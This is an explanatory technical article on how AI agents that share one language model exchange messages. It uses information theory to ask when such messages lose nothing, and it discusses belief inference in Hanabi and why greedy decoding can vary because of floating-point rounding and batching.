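# Communication between AI agents that run the same model: when it is nearly lossless and when it fails

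## How language-model agents exchange messages

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. An agent is a language model inside a larger program that gives the model instructions, carries out the actions it writes down and runs it again until the task is over. Developers often put several agents on one job. The agents send each other messages, mostly in ordinary written language, and often they all run on the same model.

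Because the agents run the same model, one can argue that they should understand each other almost perfectly. People misread each other partly because their minds differ, but two agents on one model do the same computation on whatever text they receive. If each also always picks the top-scoring next word, either could in principle work out what the other would write in any situation. By this argument, a message between them should lose almost no information, and information theory can define that loss exactly.

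Suppose two copies of a model, A and B, are preparing a software release. A has opened a file in which someone moved the release from Tuesday to Thursday. B has not opened it, so A has to tell B the new date. The new date is A's private state, which is what the sender knows and the receiver does not.

### One message from end to end

Before A writes anything, the program around the model gathers A's context, which is all the text A has to work from. Here, that text is A's instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of the file. A tokenizer splits the context into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. The model then passes the tokens through a stack of layers, which process them using the model's weights. These are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. A and B are copies only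 because they have the same weights.

Inside the layers, each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and attention mixes in information from earlier tokens. Each position has a query vector, which the model compares with the key vector at every position up to and including its own. The better the match, the more of that position's value vector goes into the result. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case by hand with the three-token context "refund order please". The last position puts about 44 percent of its weight on "order", 31 percent on "refund" and 25 percent on itself. Through attention, a date in the middle of a long file can affect the next word of a message.

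From the vector at the last position the model computes one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that first divides the logits. Suppose A has written "The release has" and only three tokens could come next.

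| Next token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| moved | 2.0 | 0.490 | 0.881 |
| slipped | 1.8 | 0.401 | 0.119 |
| changed | 0.5 | 0.109 | less than 0.000001 |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.389, 6.050 and 1.649, and dividing each by their sum, 15.088, gives the third column. At temperature 0.1 the logits become 20, 18 and 5, and "moved" goes from 1.2 times as likely as "slipped" to 7.4 times as likely. A program that samples from these new probabilities will still write "slipped" about once in eight tries, so a low temperature does not by itself make the output repeatable.

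Greedy decoding always takes the token with the highest logit instead of sampling one. People also call it temperature zero, although software has to treat that setting as a special case because the formula divides by the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal point out that if two tokens tie for the highest logit, a fixed rule such as "lowest index first" breaks the tie.

The program appends the chosen token to the context and runs the model again to get the next one. It stores the key and value vectors of all the tokens so far in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them each time. Every later score depends on the tokens already chosen, so choosing "slipped" instead of "moved" can change the rest of the sentence.

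Once A has written its message, "The release has moved to Thursday," the surrounding software determines how it reaches B. In Claude Code, a programming agent, several sessions can work as a team (an experimental feature, off by default). Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes how they exchange messages. The software writes the message to B's mailbox, a plain file on disk, and delivers it without B having to ask. It labels the message as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. In one permission mode, a classifier reviews each message first and can block it.

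The text also does not always arrive exactly as written. When a helper agent reports back to the agent that started it, Claude Code scans the report and, according to Anthropic, inserts a backslash into anything that imitates the software's own markers. It may also add a warning line at the top. A reader would hardly notice these changes, but any scheme that needs B to have exactly the tokens that A produced would fail.

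B then reads the message by running it through its layers in one parallel pass, called prefill. This fills B's own KV cache, after which B can start writing a reply. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text messages, describes this exchange as a bottleneck in which the sender compresses its internal computation into tokens and the receiver reconstructs an internal computation from them. B does this with the same weights that A used, but different text precedes the message in B's context. Attention mixes that text in, so B's vectors for "Thursday" differ from A's.

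### What two agents can share

Besides its model, an agent has a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before any conversation, and tools, such as a web search or a command line. It usually also has some memory, meaning stored notes or documents that the agent's program can fetch into the context. The program uses these parts in a loop. In each round, as Hydari and Iqbal describe it, the program builds a context from the goal, the history, the memory and the available tools. The model then generates text, and the program parses that text into an action, carries it out, and adds the result to the state for the next round. In their customer-support example, a call that looks up an order differs by a few tokens from one that escalates the case to a human, and the two calls lead to different histories from then on.

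"The same model" therefore settles only one item in a longer list of things that two agents may or may not have in common:

- the weights
- the system prompt, including the descriptions of the tools
- the history of the conversation and of past actions
- the memory
- the decoding settings, such as the temperature and, if the program samples, the seed of its random-number generator
- the hardware and the software that serve the model.

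The list can vary a lot within one product. In Claude Code, for example, the main session can start a subagent to handle a side task. It can also start a fork, which is a subagent that begins with a copy of the main session's conversation. Anthropic documents the difference.

| | Fresh subagent | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | the parent's, by default | the parent's |
| System prompt | its own | the parent's |
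| History | none, only a task description that the parent writes | everything up to the split |
| Memory | as a rule the project's instruction files, without the parent's automatic memory | whatever the parent's context already held |

The first row includes "by default" because two agents that appear to run the same model may not. A user can assign a cheaper model to a subagent. One built-in helper, which searches code, runs on Opus under some subscriptions when the main conversation runs on Fable, another of Anthropic's models. A subagent can also finish its work on a fallback model if its original model is unavailable.

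The fork comes closest to what the strong claim seems to describe. At the moment of the split, parent and fork have the same weights and context, and with the same decoding settings they would be identical agents in the strict sense. They would also have nothing to tell each other until one had read or done something that the other had not, and by then their contexts would differ. The claim therefore has to be about copies whose contexts partly overlap, and the main difficulty is determining how large the overlap must be.

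Users often cannot control the last two items on the list. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or the related sampling settings. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* describes the same change for that model: a request that sets a temperature still goes through, but the setting has no effect. Customers of these models therefore cannot request greedy decoding, which is one of the claim's premises. People who run a model with published weights on their own machines can still choose greedy decoding. Hardware and serving software matter because small rounding differences can change a close choice between tokens, so even greedy decoding does not always produce the same output.

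### Why developers run one model in several roles

Most multi-agent systems use a single model throughout, according to *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026). The paper explains that allowing a different model for each agent means searching over models as well as prompts, tools and the order of work, and that software for designing such systems automatically tends to avoid the larger search. Research simulations often use one model too. In *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for instance, every agent in one set-up runs on Qwen3-Coder-Next but has a different persona and objective.

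Most of the benefits of splitting up work do not depend on using different models. Anthropic's developer guide lists several. A research subagent can read dozens of files and return a short summary, which keeps material the main agent will not need again out of its context. Independent subtasks can run in parallel and finish in the time the slowest one takes. A developer can give a reviewer detailed instructions that other agents do not need, and withhold tools that change files. These benefits come from giving copies different contexts, which also creates the private states that the copies then have to communicate.

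Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents started with an identical prompt, and each had its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while separate agents that could not communicate, each assigned a stretch of code, found 21 using 6.5 million. These totals overstate the group's advantage, because about half of its finds lay outside the directories where the separate agents had to look. Inside those directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per flaw. Although the 45 agents began with the same prompt, they went on to specialise in different kinds of flaw, so they soon had findings that the others lacked.

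### Three ways to use a shared model

**Reading each other's text.** A and B communicated through text in the example above, as agents do in nearly all deployed systems. The shared weights help only indirectly. B is likely to interpret a phrase much as A would, since both learned the language from the same training, but B still reads the message in its own context. If the agents are tracking different releases, "the release has moved to Thursday" may seem clear to B, yet B may apply it to the wrong release.

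**Recomputing each other's output.** B can find out what A would write by running the model on A's context. Hydari and Iqbal argue that this works in principle. If two replicas have the same weights, tokenizer, decoding code and context, and their arithmetic gives identical results, they compute the same probabilities for the first token. With greedy decoding or synchronized random-number generators, they also pick the same token. Their contexts then still match for the second token, and the same reasoning applies to the rest of the text.

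*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* extends this from one text to a whole team. One copy that takes on each role in turn will reproduce the separate agents' transcript if the tools are deterministic, the choice of who acts next depends only on the visible history and the tools' results, and decoding is deterministic or uses shared randomness. Formally, the two procedures give the same probability distribution over transcripts. The proof is short because each call has the same input in both procedures.

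The proof gives each agent its own role prompt plus the full common history, so it doesn't cover cases where one agent has read a file that the others lack. The experiments in the same work are less strict than the proof. They put each role prompt at the end of the conversation, although separate agents would have it at the start, and they compare benchmark scores. A single agent did about as well as the team, which is useful for reducing costs, but the two could get equal scores while producing different text.

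B cannot rerun A exactly, because B does not have the file, but it can test possibilities. B could run the model on a version of A's context in which the file gives Thursday, then on one in which it gives Friday, and see which version produces the message that arrived. This would let B draw conclusions from A's exact choice of words as well as from their ordinary meaning. B would need a good idea of everything else in A's context, and the different possibilities would have to lead to different messages. If A would have written "I've checked the file" whichever date the file gave, B cannot recover the date by rerunning the model.

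Copies of a model produce strikingly similar output in similar situations. Anthropic reports that when 30 agents on one model came online together to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". People would be very unlikely to do that. The other 12 agents did something else, so a receiver that relied on exact prediction would have been wrong about them.

**Passing internal states.** Instead of text, A can send B some of the numbers that its model has computed: embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer), hidden states (the vectors that a layer outputs), or the KV cache. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists methods of each kind. For example, CIPHER sends a weighted average of the embeddings of all the tokens that A might have written next, and LatentMAS sends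 the KV cache layer by layer.

A shared model makes this far easier. *KVMARK* (2026) explains that a cache from one agent has the right dimensions for another agent's attention layers if both have the same architecture, meaning the same arrangement of layers and vector sizes. If they also share weights, A's cache comes from the same learned computation that B uses, so B can continue from it as though B had processed A's context itself. In the example, B would work from A's reading of the file, and A would not have to decide which parts to mention. The drawback, Liu stresses, is that people cannot read such a message without special tools.

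## What it means for a message to lose nothing

We should judge a message by how much B still does not know after receiving it, whether A sends text or a KV cache. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, took the basic problem of communication to be reproducing at one point a message selected at another. By that standard, A's message about the release loses nothing if B receives the same characters that A wrote, even if they are only "I've checked the file" and B wants the release date. Shannon's mathematics can still measure that loss if B has to recover A's private state and not just A's text.

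### Uncertainty before and after the message

S is A's private state, which is whatever A's context contains and B's does not. For now, we assume that is only the date in the file. M is the message, and C is the context both agents share, such as common instructions. Both agents also have the same weights and decoding settings, but these stay fixed, so we don't give them a symbol.

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. If the possibilities have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, a choice among eight equally likely dates has three bits, and a certain outcome has zero. A vertical bar means "given", so $H(S \mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the date for a reader who has only the shared context.

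The remaining ambiguity is the uncertainty about the date that an ideal reader still has after reading the message:

$$H(S \mid M, C)$$

A message is lossless when no information is lost to an ideal reader, who draws every conclusion that the message and the shared context allow. A real agent may draw fewer conclusions.

The information that the message conveys is the drop from the first uncertainty to the second. One can also calculate it from the sender's side. Take how unpredictable the message is to someone with only the shared context, and subtract how unpredictable it would still be to someone who also knew the private state:

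$$I(S;M \mid C) = H(S \mid C) - H(S \mid M,C) = H(M \mid C) - H(M \mid S,C)$$

The last term is noise, meaning variation in the message that is unrelated to the date. Greedy decoding sets it to zero, because the same state and the same shared context always produce the same message. But the message may still carry no information about the date. If A writes "I've checked the file" whatever the date, $H(M \mid C)$ is also zero. Under greedy decoding, the remaining ambiguity is zero only if the map from states to messages is one-to-one, so that no two possible dates lead to the same message.

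A message can also be lossless even if the sender might word it differently the next time. Suppose A samples its wording and writes either "The release has moved to Thursday" or "The release has slipped to Thursday". B cannot predict which verb A will use, but learns the date either way. Sampling loses information only when different states can produce the same message.

Entropy is an average, so communication can be nearly lossless and still fail every time a rare state occurs. Suppose the file shows the planned date 99 times in 100, and A writes the same message when the file shows a different date. The remaining ambiguity is only 0.08 bits, yet B misses every change of date.

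### Two yes/no answers

Suppose A has read one of two equally likely test reports, one clean and one patchy. B asks whether the software is ready, and A answers yes or no. The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 after the clean report and 0.4 after the patchy one.

If A samples its answer, it says "yes" 65 percent of the time overall, and the entropy of the answer is 0.934 bits. For someone who knows which report A read, the entropy is 0.469 bits after the clean report and 0.971 after the patchy one, an average of 0.720. The answer therefore conveys 0.934 − 0.720, or about 0.21 bits. A "yes" raises B's probability that A read the clean report from 50 to 69 percent, and a "no" lowers it to 14 percent. With greedy decoding, A always says "yes" after the clean report and "no" after the patchy one, so the answer conveys the full bit.

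If the second probability is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the noise is still 0.720 bits, because a 60–40 choice is as uncertain as a 40–60 one. But the two reports now lead to more similar answers. "Yes" comes up 75 percent of the time, so the entropy of the answer falls to 0.811 bits and sampling conveys only about 0.09 bits. With greedy decoding, B learns nothing, because "yes" is the more likely answer after either report and A always says it.

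Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token and discards how close the choice was. This removes noise when the top token differs between states, but when the top token is the same, it removes the only evidence that the states differ. Sampling preserves that evidence, and repeated samples can reveal it. If B collects twenty independently sampled answers in the second case, it can expect about 18 yeses after the clean report and 12 after the patchy one, whereas twenty greedy answers would all be "yes" after either report.

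### Sampling with a shared seed

A sampling program takes its random numbers from a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose starting value, the seed, fixes every number it produces. Hydari and Iqbal describe the sampling step as a line from 0 to 1, divided into segments whose lengths are the tokens' probabilities. The program draws a number and picks the token whose segment contains it. According to *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking the output of hosted models, most current serving software instead adds a random number, scaled by the temperature, to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. In both procedures, the same logits and the same seed give the same token.

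If B knows A's seed, the seed is part of the shared context and $H(M \mid S,C)$ is zero, as with greedy decoding. Sampling with a shared seed and greedy decoding are both repeatable only if the logits come out the same, which small numerical differences can prevent.

However, the two methods convey different amounts of information. In the first yes/no case, suppose A answers "yes" after either report when the number is below 0.4, and "no" after either when it is 0.9 or more. In between, which happens half the time, A answers "yes" after the clean report and "no" after the patchy one. B has the number, so it can tell when the answer is informative. It gets a full bit half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 0.5 bits. In the second case, the answer is informative only when the number is between 0.6 and 0.9, so the average is 0.3 bits.

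| Probability of "yes" after the two reports | Sampling, seed unknown to B | Greedy decoding | Sampling, seed shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.21 bits | 1 bit | 0.5 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.09 bits | 0 bits | 0.3 bits |

So the claim about copies requires B to know everything, apart from the private state, that A's choice of token depended on, but it does not require a temperature of zero. In practice a seed may be less reliable than this suggests. Hydari and Iqbal note that some commercial services accept a seed but promise only a best effort at repeating the output.

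### The argument in premises

The case for near-lossless communication between copies needs three premises:

1. A's message is a fixed function of its private state and the shared context.
2. Private states that differ in a way that matters lead to different messages.
3. B can invert the function, which means working back from the message to the state.

If all three premises are true, B ends up with all the information that matters. Deterministic decoding supports the first premise. Shared weights support part of the third, because B has a copy of the function that produced the message. Neither deterministic decoding nor shared weights support the second.

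The model computes its message from A's whole context. Besides the date, that context may include the rest of the file, the results of earlier tool calls and an exchange with a user about tone. Any of these can change the wording, and the changes look like noise to B, which lacks that material, even though A decodes greedily. The first premise, that the message is a fixed function of S, therefore holds only if S includes everything in A's context that B does not have. B then has to recover much more than the date, or consider what A would have written under many versions of the surrounding material.

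For a plain message such as "The release has moved to Thursday", the surrounding material probably changes only A's phrasing in most cases, not the date. But B can understand that sentence through ordinary English, without predicting A's exact words, so successful communication here doesn't support the part of the argument that depended on identical computation.

Greedy decoding does not ensure that different hidden states produce different messages, because it never compares a message with those that other states would have produced. *StateBridge* (2026), which proposes that agents exchange hidden states, notes that text is a many-to-one map of the sender's hidden states. If two sets of hidden states yield the same tokens, the receiver cannot tell them apart. However much information the hidden states contain, a message of $K$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$ carries at most $K \log_2 V$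 bits. For 64 tokens and a vocabulary of about 150,000, that is roughly 1,100 bits.

That is ample room for a date. The limit starts to matter when A has read long documents and has to leave most of them out. Even then, much of what A leaves out may be useless to B, which is why the premise speaks only of differences that matter. To make this exact, let Y be whatever B has to judge correctly. The loss is the extra uncertainty about Y that comes from having the message in place of the private state:

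$$H(Y \mid M,C) - H(Y \mid S,C)$$

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured this loss under conditions close to those of the argument. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and in the main experiments each output was generated once at temperature zero. In the simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Each reports the probability that they match. If the order and the delivery are independent, and each is equally likely to be either type, the honest report is 50 percent whichever connector an agent has seen. Both reports are true and would be the same on every run, but together they give no information about whether the connectors match, so the one bit needed to answer that question is lost.

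Reporting probabilities works well in other tasks. Chu and Shen gave each of three agents a sensor that was right 70 percent of the time about whether a machine was faulty. If the odds start even, an agent reports a 70 percent chance of a fault after a "faulty" reading and a 30 percent chance after the opposite reading, so anyone who sees the report can tell what the reading was. A formula that adds the reports on a log-odds scale, counting shared evidence only once, recovered the exact combined probability in all 32 cases for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model.

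In a harder version of the connector task that also had requirements for capacity and temperature, the same formula gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications themselves gave 60 out of 60. Only 18 of the 64 possible combinations in that task are compatible, so an agent that always answered "no" would have done about as well as the probability reports. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors did not come from their arithmetic. In another test, Chu and Shen varied the theoretical loss over nine settings, and the larger Qwen model's measured penalty stayed within about 0.03 bits of it.

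Sometimes A cannot know which differences matter, because that depends on something only B knows. Suppose A has a repair manual with a yes/no entry for each of $K$ error codes, and B knows which code occurred. If only A can send messages, it must send a message whose length grows in proportion to $K$ for B to get a reliable answer. If B can send the code first, that takes $\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ bits and A's reply takes one more, for a total of seven bits with 64 codes.

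Chu and Shen tested this with a limit of 64 tokens for all the messages together. Both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agent with the code spoke first, compared with 74 when the agent with the manual sent entries without being asked. Those entries had the form "E017=1", so only part of a long manual fitted. When a program packed the manual into hexadecimal digits, manuals of up to 64 codes fitted in full, and both methods scored 50 out of 50 on a smaller sample. Sending the manual in a compact form can therefore replace asking a question, as long as there is room for everything that B might ask about.

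An agent may also fail to ask. Gemma, a smaller model from another family, left the code out of 32 of its 50 exchanges. It answered 35 questions correctly, about as many as we would expect if it had guessed on those 32 and got the other 18 right.

B runs the same model as A, but it has no program that turns a message back into the context that produced it. B can only test possible contexts, as in the earlier comparison of Thursday and Friday, and to do this it has to know or guess everything else that A had in front of it.

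B can also fail on a message that contains everything it needs. In Chu and Shen's largest lookup test, a program sent the complete manual, 1,024 entries in hexadecimal, and the larger Qwen model had to find the entry it needed. It answered 22 of 25 questions correctly with up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning and all 25 with up to 32,768, though the remaining ambiguity was zero both times. This shows that a reader may need a lot of computation to use information it already has. The tasks are artificial and use rigid message formats, so they don't show how often working agents misread a complete message.

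### Copies with identical contexts

All three premises are trivially true when A and B have identical contexts. Only one private state is then possible, so $H(S \mid C)$ is zero before either agent writes anything. Whatever A sends conveys no information and leaves no ambiguity, so zero remaining ambiguity shows that a message succeeded only if there was some uncertainty beforehand.

Research on voting shows a milder form of the same redundancy. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two diverse agents matched or beat sixteen homogeneous ones across seven benchmarks. It attributes this to the number of non-redundant sources of information in the agents' outputs, which grows much more slowly than the number of agents when the agents are alike. The comparison measures the value of extra opinions, not how well the agents would understand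 each other. But if the agents have identical contexts and use greedy decoding, they all produce the same output, so neither extra votes nor messages between them add information.

Identical copies can still usefully divide up work when neither has any private information. Under entropy, anything that agent B could work out counts as something B already knows. Suppose A and B have the same mathematical problem, and A has spent an hour on it, decoding greedily and using no outside tools. A's reasoning follows entirely from what both agents started with, so B could reproduce all of it. A's answer therefore conveys zero bits in the information-theoretic sense, but it saves B an hour.

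### Reading an action by simulating the player

Researchers have built agents for the card game Hanabi that work backwards from a partner's choices to the information behind them. Two to five players try to lay down cards in five colours, each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. Players can give hints, such as "your third and fifth cards are 1s", but every hint uses up one of a limited supply of tokens. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tests language models on Hanabi because players have to reason about what the others know and have few ways of telling them anything.

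The receiver of a hint can learn from its content and from the fact that the other player chose it over every alternative. To learn from the choice, the receiver needs to know the other player's policy, the rule that assigns an action to each situation.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) presents a method in which all players know the policy. They also keep a public belief, a set of probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what everyone can observe. They all calculate it in the same way from the same observations, so they get the same result.

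Before each move, the public policy produces a plan, which lists what the acting player will do for each set of cards that player might be looking at. The player finds the real cards in the plan and takes the listed action. The other players know the plan without knowing which line of it applied. They cross out every line that would have led to a different action:

$$P(f \mid u) \propto \mathbf{1}[\hat\pi(f)=u]\; P(f)$$

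Here $f$ is what the acting player sees, $u$ is the action and $\hat\pi$ is the plan. The bracketed term is 1 if the plan assigns $u$ to $f$ and 0 otherwise. The program picks plans with some randomness to try out new ones, but the players share a random seed before the game, so they always pick the same plan. This applies the shared-seed method from the yes/no example to whole plans.

In two-player games the system averaged 24.17 points. In training it learned several conventions, including one in which a hint about red or yellow cards also means that the partner's newest card is safe to play. The partner played that card next more than 80 percent of the time. Accounting for such conventions left about 40 percent less uncertainty about the hidden hands than using only the literal hints and the card counts. Much of the information these players exchanged was therefore available only to someone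 who knew the policy, and a partner trained separately might not know it.

Random play weakens this kind of evidence. Learning programs deliberately make some random moves in order to discover better ones. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the damage for a player who chooses uniformly at random among $|U|$ actions with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise takes the action that the policy rates best. The probability of a given action is then

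$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[u = u^*] + \frac{\varepsilon}{|U|}$$

where $u^*$ is the best-rated action for the cards in question. The second part is the same for all cards, so no possibility drops out completely.

Take two equally likely cards and two actions, where the policy assigns a different action to each card. Without random moves, seeing the first action makes the first card certain. If 10 percent of play is uniformly random, the first action has a probability of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95 with the first card and 0.05 with the second. The updated probability of the first card is

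$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.05} = 0.95$$

The observer's certainty has fallen from 1 to 0.95, and the action conveys 0.71 bits instead of 1. The effect grows quickly with the number of possibilities. Suppose there are 20 actions and 1,000 equally likely hands, and only one hand calls for the action the player took. The observer would know the hand if the player never acted randomly, but with 10 percent random play the probability of that hand is only about 0.15, because each of the other 999 hands could have led to the same action by chance.

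Hu and Foerster addressed this by showing teammates two actions during training, the one played and the one the policy rated best. The second has no random component, so the teammate can learn from it as if there were no exploration. After training, the random moves stop and the two actions are the same. In a small test game with a maximum of 10 points, the extra input raised the average from about 9.5 to 9.97. In five-player Hanabi, the average score over 13 training runs was 22.06, against 21.18 for the best method without the extra input. With two or three players, there was hardly any difference.

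Their system uses a neural network with a memory of past moves instead of calculating the probabilities explicitly. The network can learn to respond to a teammate's action roughly as the calculation would recommend. In two-player games, it did about as well as the Bayesian Action Decoder, which does the calculation explicitly. Its best run averaged 24.08, against 23.92 for the decoder, when both score zero for any game in which the team uses up its three permitted mistakes.

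### What simulation costs

Explicit simulation takes a lot of computation even in a game with 50 cards, where two players can start with about $6.2 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of hands. Foerster and colleagues' program sampled 3,000 hands at each update in training and 20,000 in the final games, rather than going through them all. It also stored a separate probability for each card, as though the cards were nearly independent. For stability, it blended one percent of a simpler belief, which ignored the partner's choices, into the final one. Without a safeguard like this, a single wrong prediction about the partner can permanently rule out the true hand.

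In *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020), players start from an agreed policy and search for better moves during the game. This raised the best score from 24.08 to 24.61. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) reports that the method takes about four seconds a move on five processor cores and a graphics processor when one player searches. Including both players' moves would mean considering about $20^{20}$ joint policies.

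*Learned Belief Search* (2021) describes the amount of computation required as a major limitation of earlier search methods for settings with hidden information. Computing exact beliefs requires running the partner's policy on every hand the player might hold.

If B did the same with text, it would have the advantage of not needing to generate anything, because it already has A's message. For each possible context, it could run one parallel pass and check whether every token of the message would have been the top choice. Seven possible dates would take seven passes, but if B were also unsure about ten unrelated yes/no facts in A's context, it would need 7 × 1,024 = 7,168 passes, each over a full context. Unlike the possible hands in Hanabi, the possible contents of a file also can't all be listed.

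Ordinary language-model agents don't do this when they read a message. B runs the text through its layers once. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, a standard pass applies the same operations in the same order, without branching or searching through alternatives. Training may have given the model some sense of why people choose one phrase over another, much as Hu and Foerster's network learned to read actions without an explicit calculation. But this learned interpretation isn't guaranteed to recover the state that produced a particular message.

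*LLM-Hanabi* (2025) prompts a model that receives a hint to explain why its teammate gave it, and a model that gives a hint to describe how its teammate will interpret it. The receiver writes out a guess about its teammate's reasons, but it does not run the teammate's policy on the hands the receiver might be holding.

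## Whether greedy decoding gives the same output twice

B can run the model on exactly A's context, take the top token every time, and still get different text from A's. So far we have assumed that equal weights and equal contexts give equal logits. That would be true in exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, and the rounding depends partly on things neither agent controls.

### From a rounding error to a different word

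A computer stores fractions with a limited number of digits, so it rounds the result of each addition to the nearest number it can store, and the total can depend on the order of addition. Many language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.0078 apart. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding 0.0016 to 1 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also leaves 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. In FP32, a 32-bit format, both orders give the same total here, although in another of their examples even the FP32 totals differ in the last digit.

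Each logit comes from many long sums, and the order in which the numbers are added can depend on how busy the server is. A server usually processes requests from several users together, as a batch, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip with many cores. For each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, the GPU runs a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among the cores. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums by itself. A small batch may have too few sums to keep all the cores busy, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, gives the pieces to different cores and adds up the partial results. This groups the numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

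*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that this is the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. He points out that a language model normally generates text without any operation whose result depends on the order in which a GPU's cores finish. That unpredictable order had been a common explanation for the variation, and Yuan and colleagues also attribute the order of addition to the scheduling of parallel threads. When Horace He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got identical results every time. But when he multiplied a single row by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows, the results for that row differed.

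A later experiment supports He's explanation. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test sequence twice alone before running it in a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same top token. The server's output is therefore a fixed function of the whole batch, but each user knows only their own request. The server lacks batch invariance, the property that a request's result does not depend on the other requests in its batch.

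Usually these small shifts don't matter, because the top token leads by more than the rounding error. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which it did not. Two runs of one model on the same question had produced identical text up to some point, and then gave these probabilities for the next token:

| Next token | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
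| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

Greedy decoding produced "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. If these are probabilities at temperature 1, the gap between the two words' logits is the natural log of the ratio of their probabilities, which is ln(49.75/43.91), or about 0.125, in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so a single rounding step would explain the change if the logits are in that range.

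Rounding explains only the first word that differs. After that, the two runs have different contexts, so their logits no longer differ only slightly, and the texts can differ in content as well as wording. An agent's actions can change too. In another of Hydari and Iqbal's examples, a database query for customers whose status is "active" returns different rows from one that also includes "pending" customers.

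### A thousand runs at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and stopped each answer at 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed in how they named Feynman's birthplace, which 992 runs gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Those eight runs produced at most eight of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have split many more times later.

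The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have had a less than 8 percent chance of matching in full. An agent that tried to reproduce another's 1,000-token answer on this server would therefore usually have failed, even with the same weights, prompt and decoding rule.

The lab then replaced the kernels for normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. Attention is the hardest of the three because its sums run over all the earlier tokens, and ordinary software splits these tokens into pieces according to how many cores it needs to keep busy. With 1,000 tokens in the KV cache, it might use four pieces of 250 one time and a different number the next. The new attention kernel always uses pieces of 256 tokens, which in this example leaves a final piece of 232. The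 kernel also has to add in the same order whether the earlier tokens are already in the cache or arrive together with the new one. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

Making the software deterministic slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, still about 62 percent longer than with the standard software.

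Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding in 12 settings, varying the type of GPU (two types), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). One of the tests was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 settings, in percentage points. FP16 is a 16-bit format like BF16, but it stores numbers more precisely and over a smaller range.

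| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer and so have many more chances to diverge. The Qwen reasoning model's answers also varied in length, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens under BF16.

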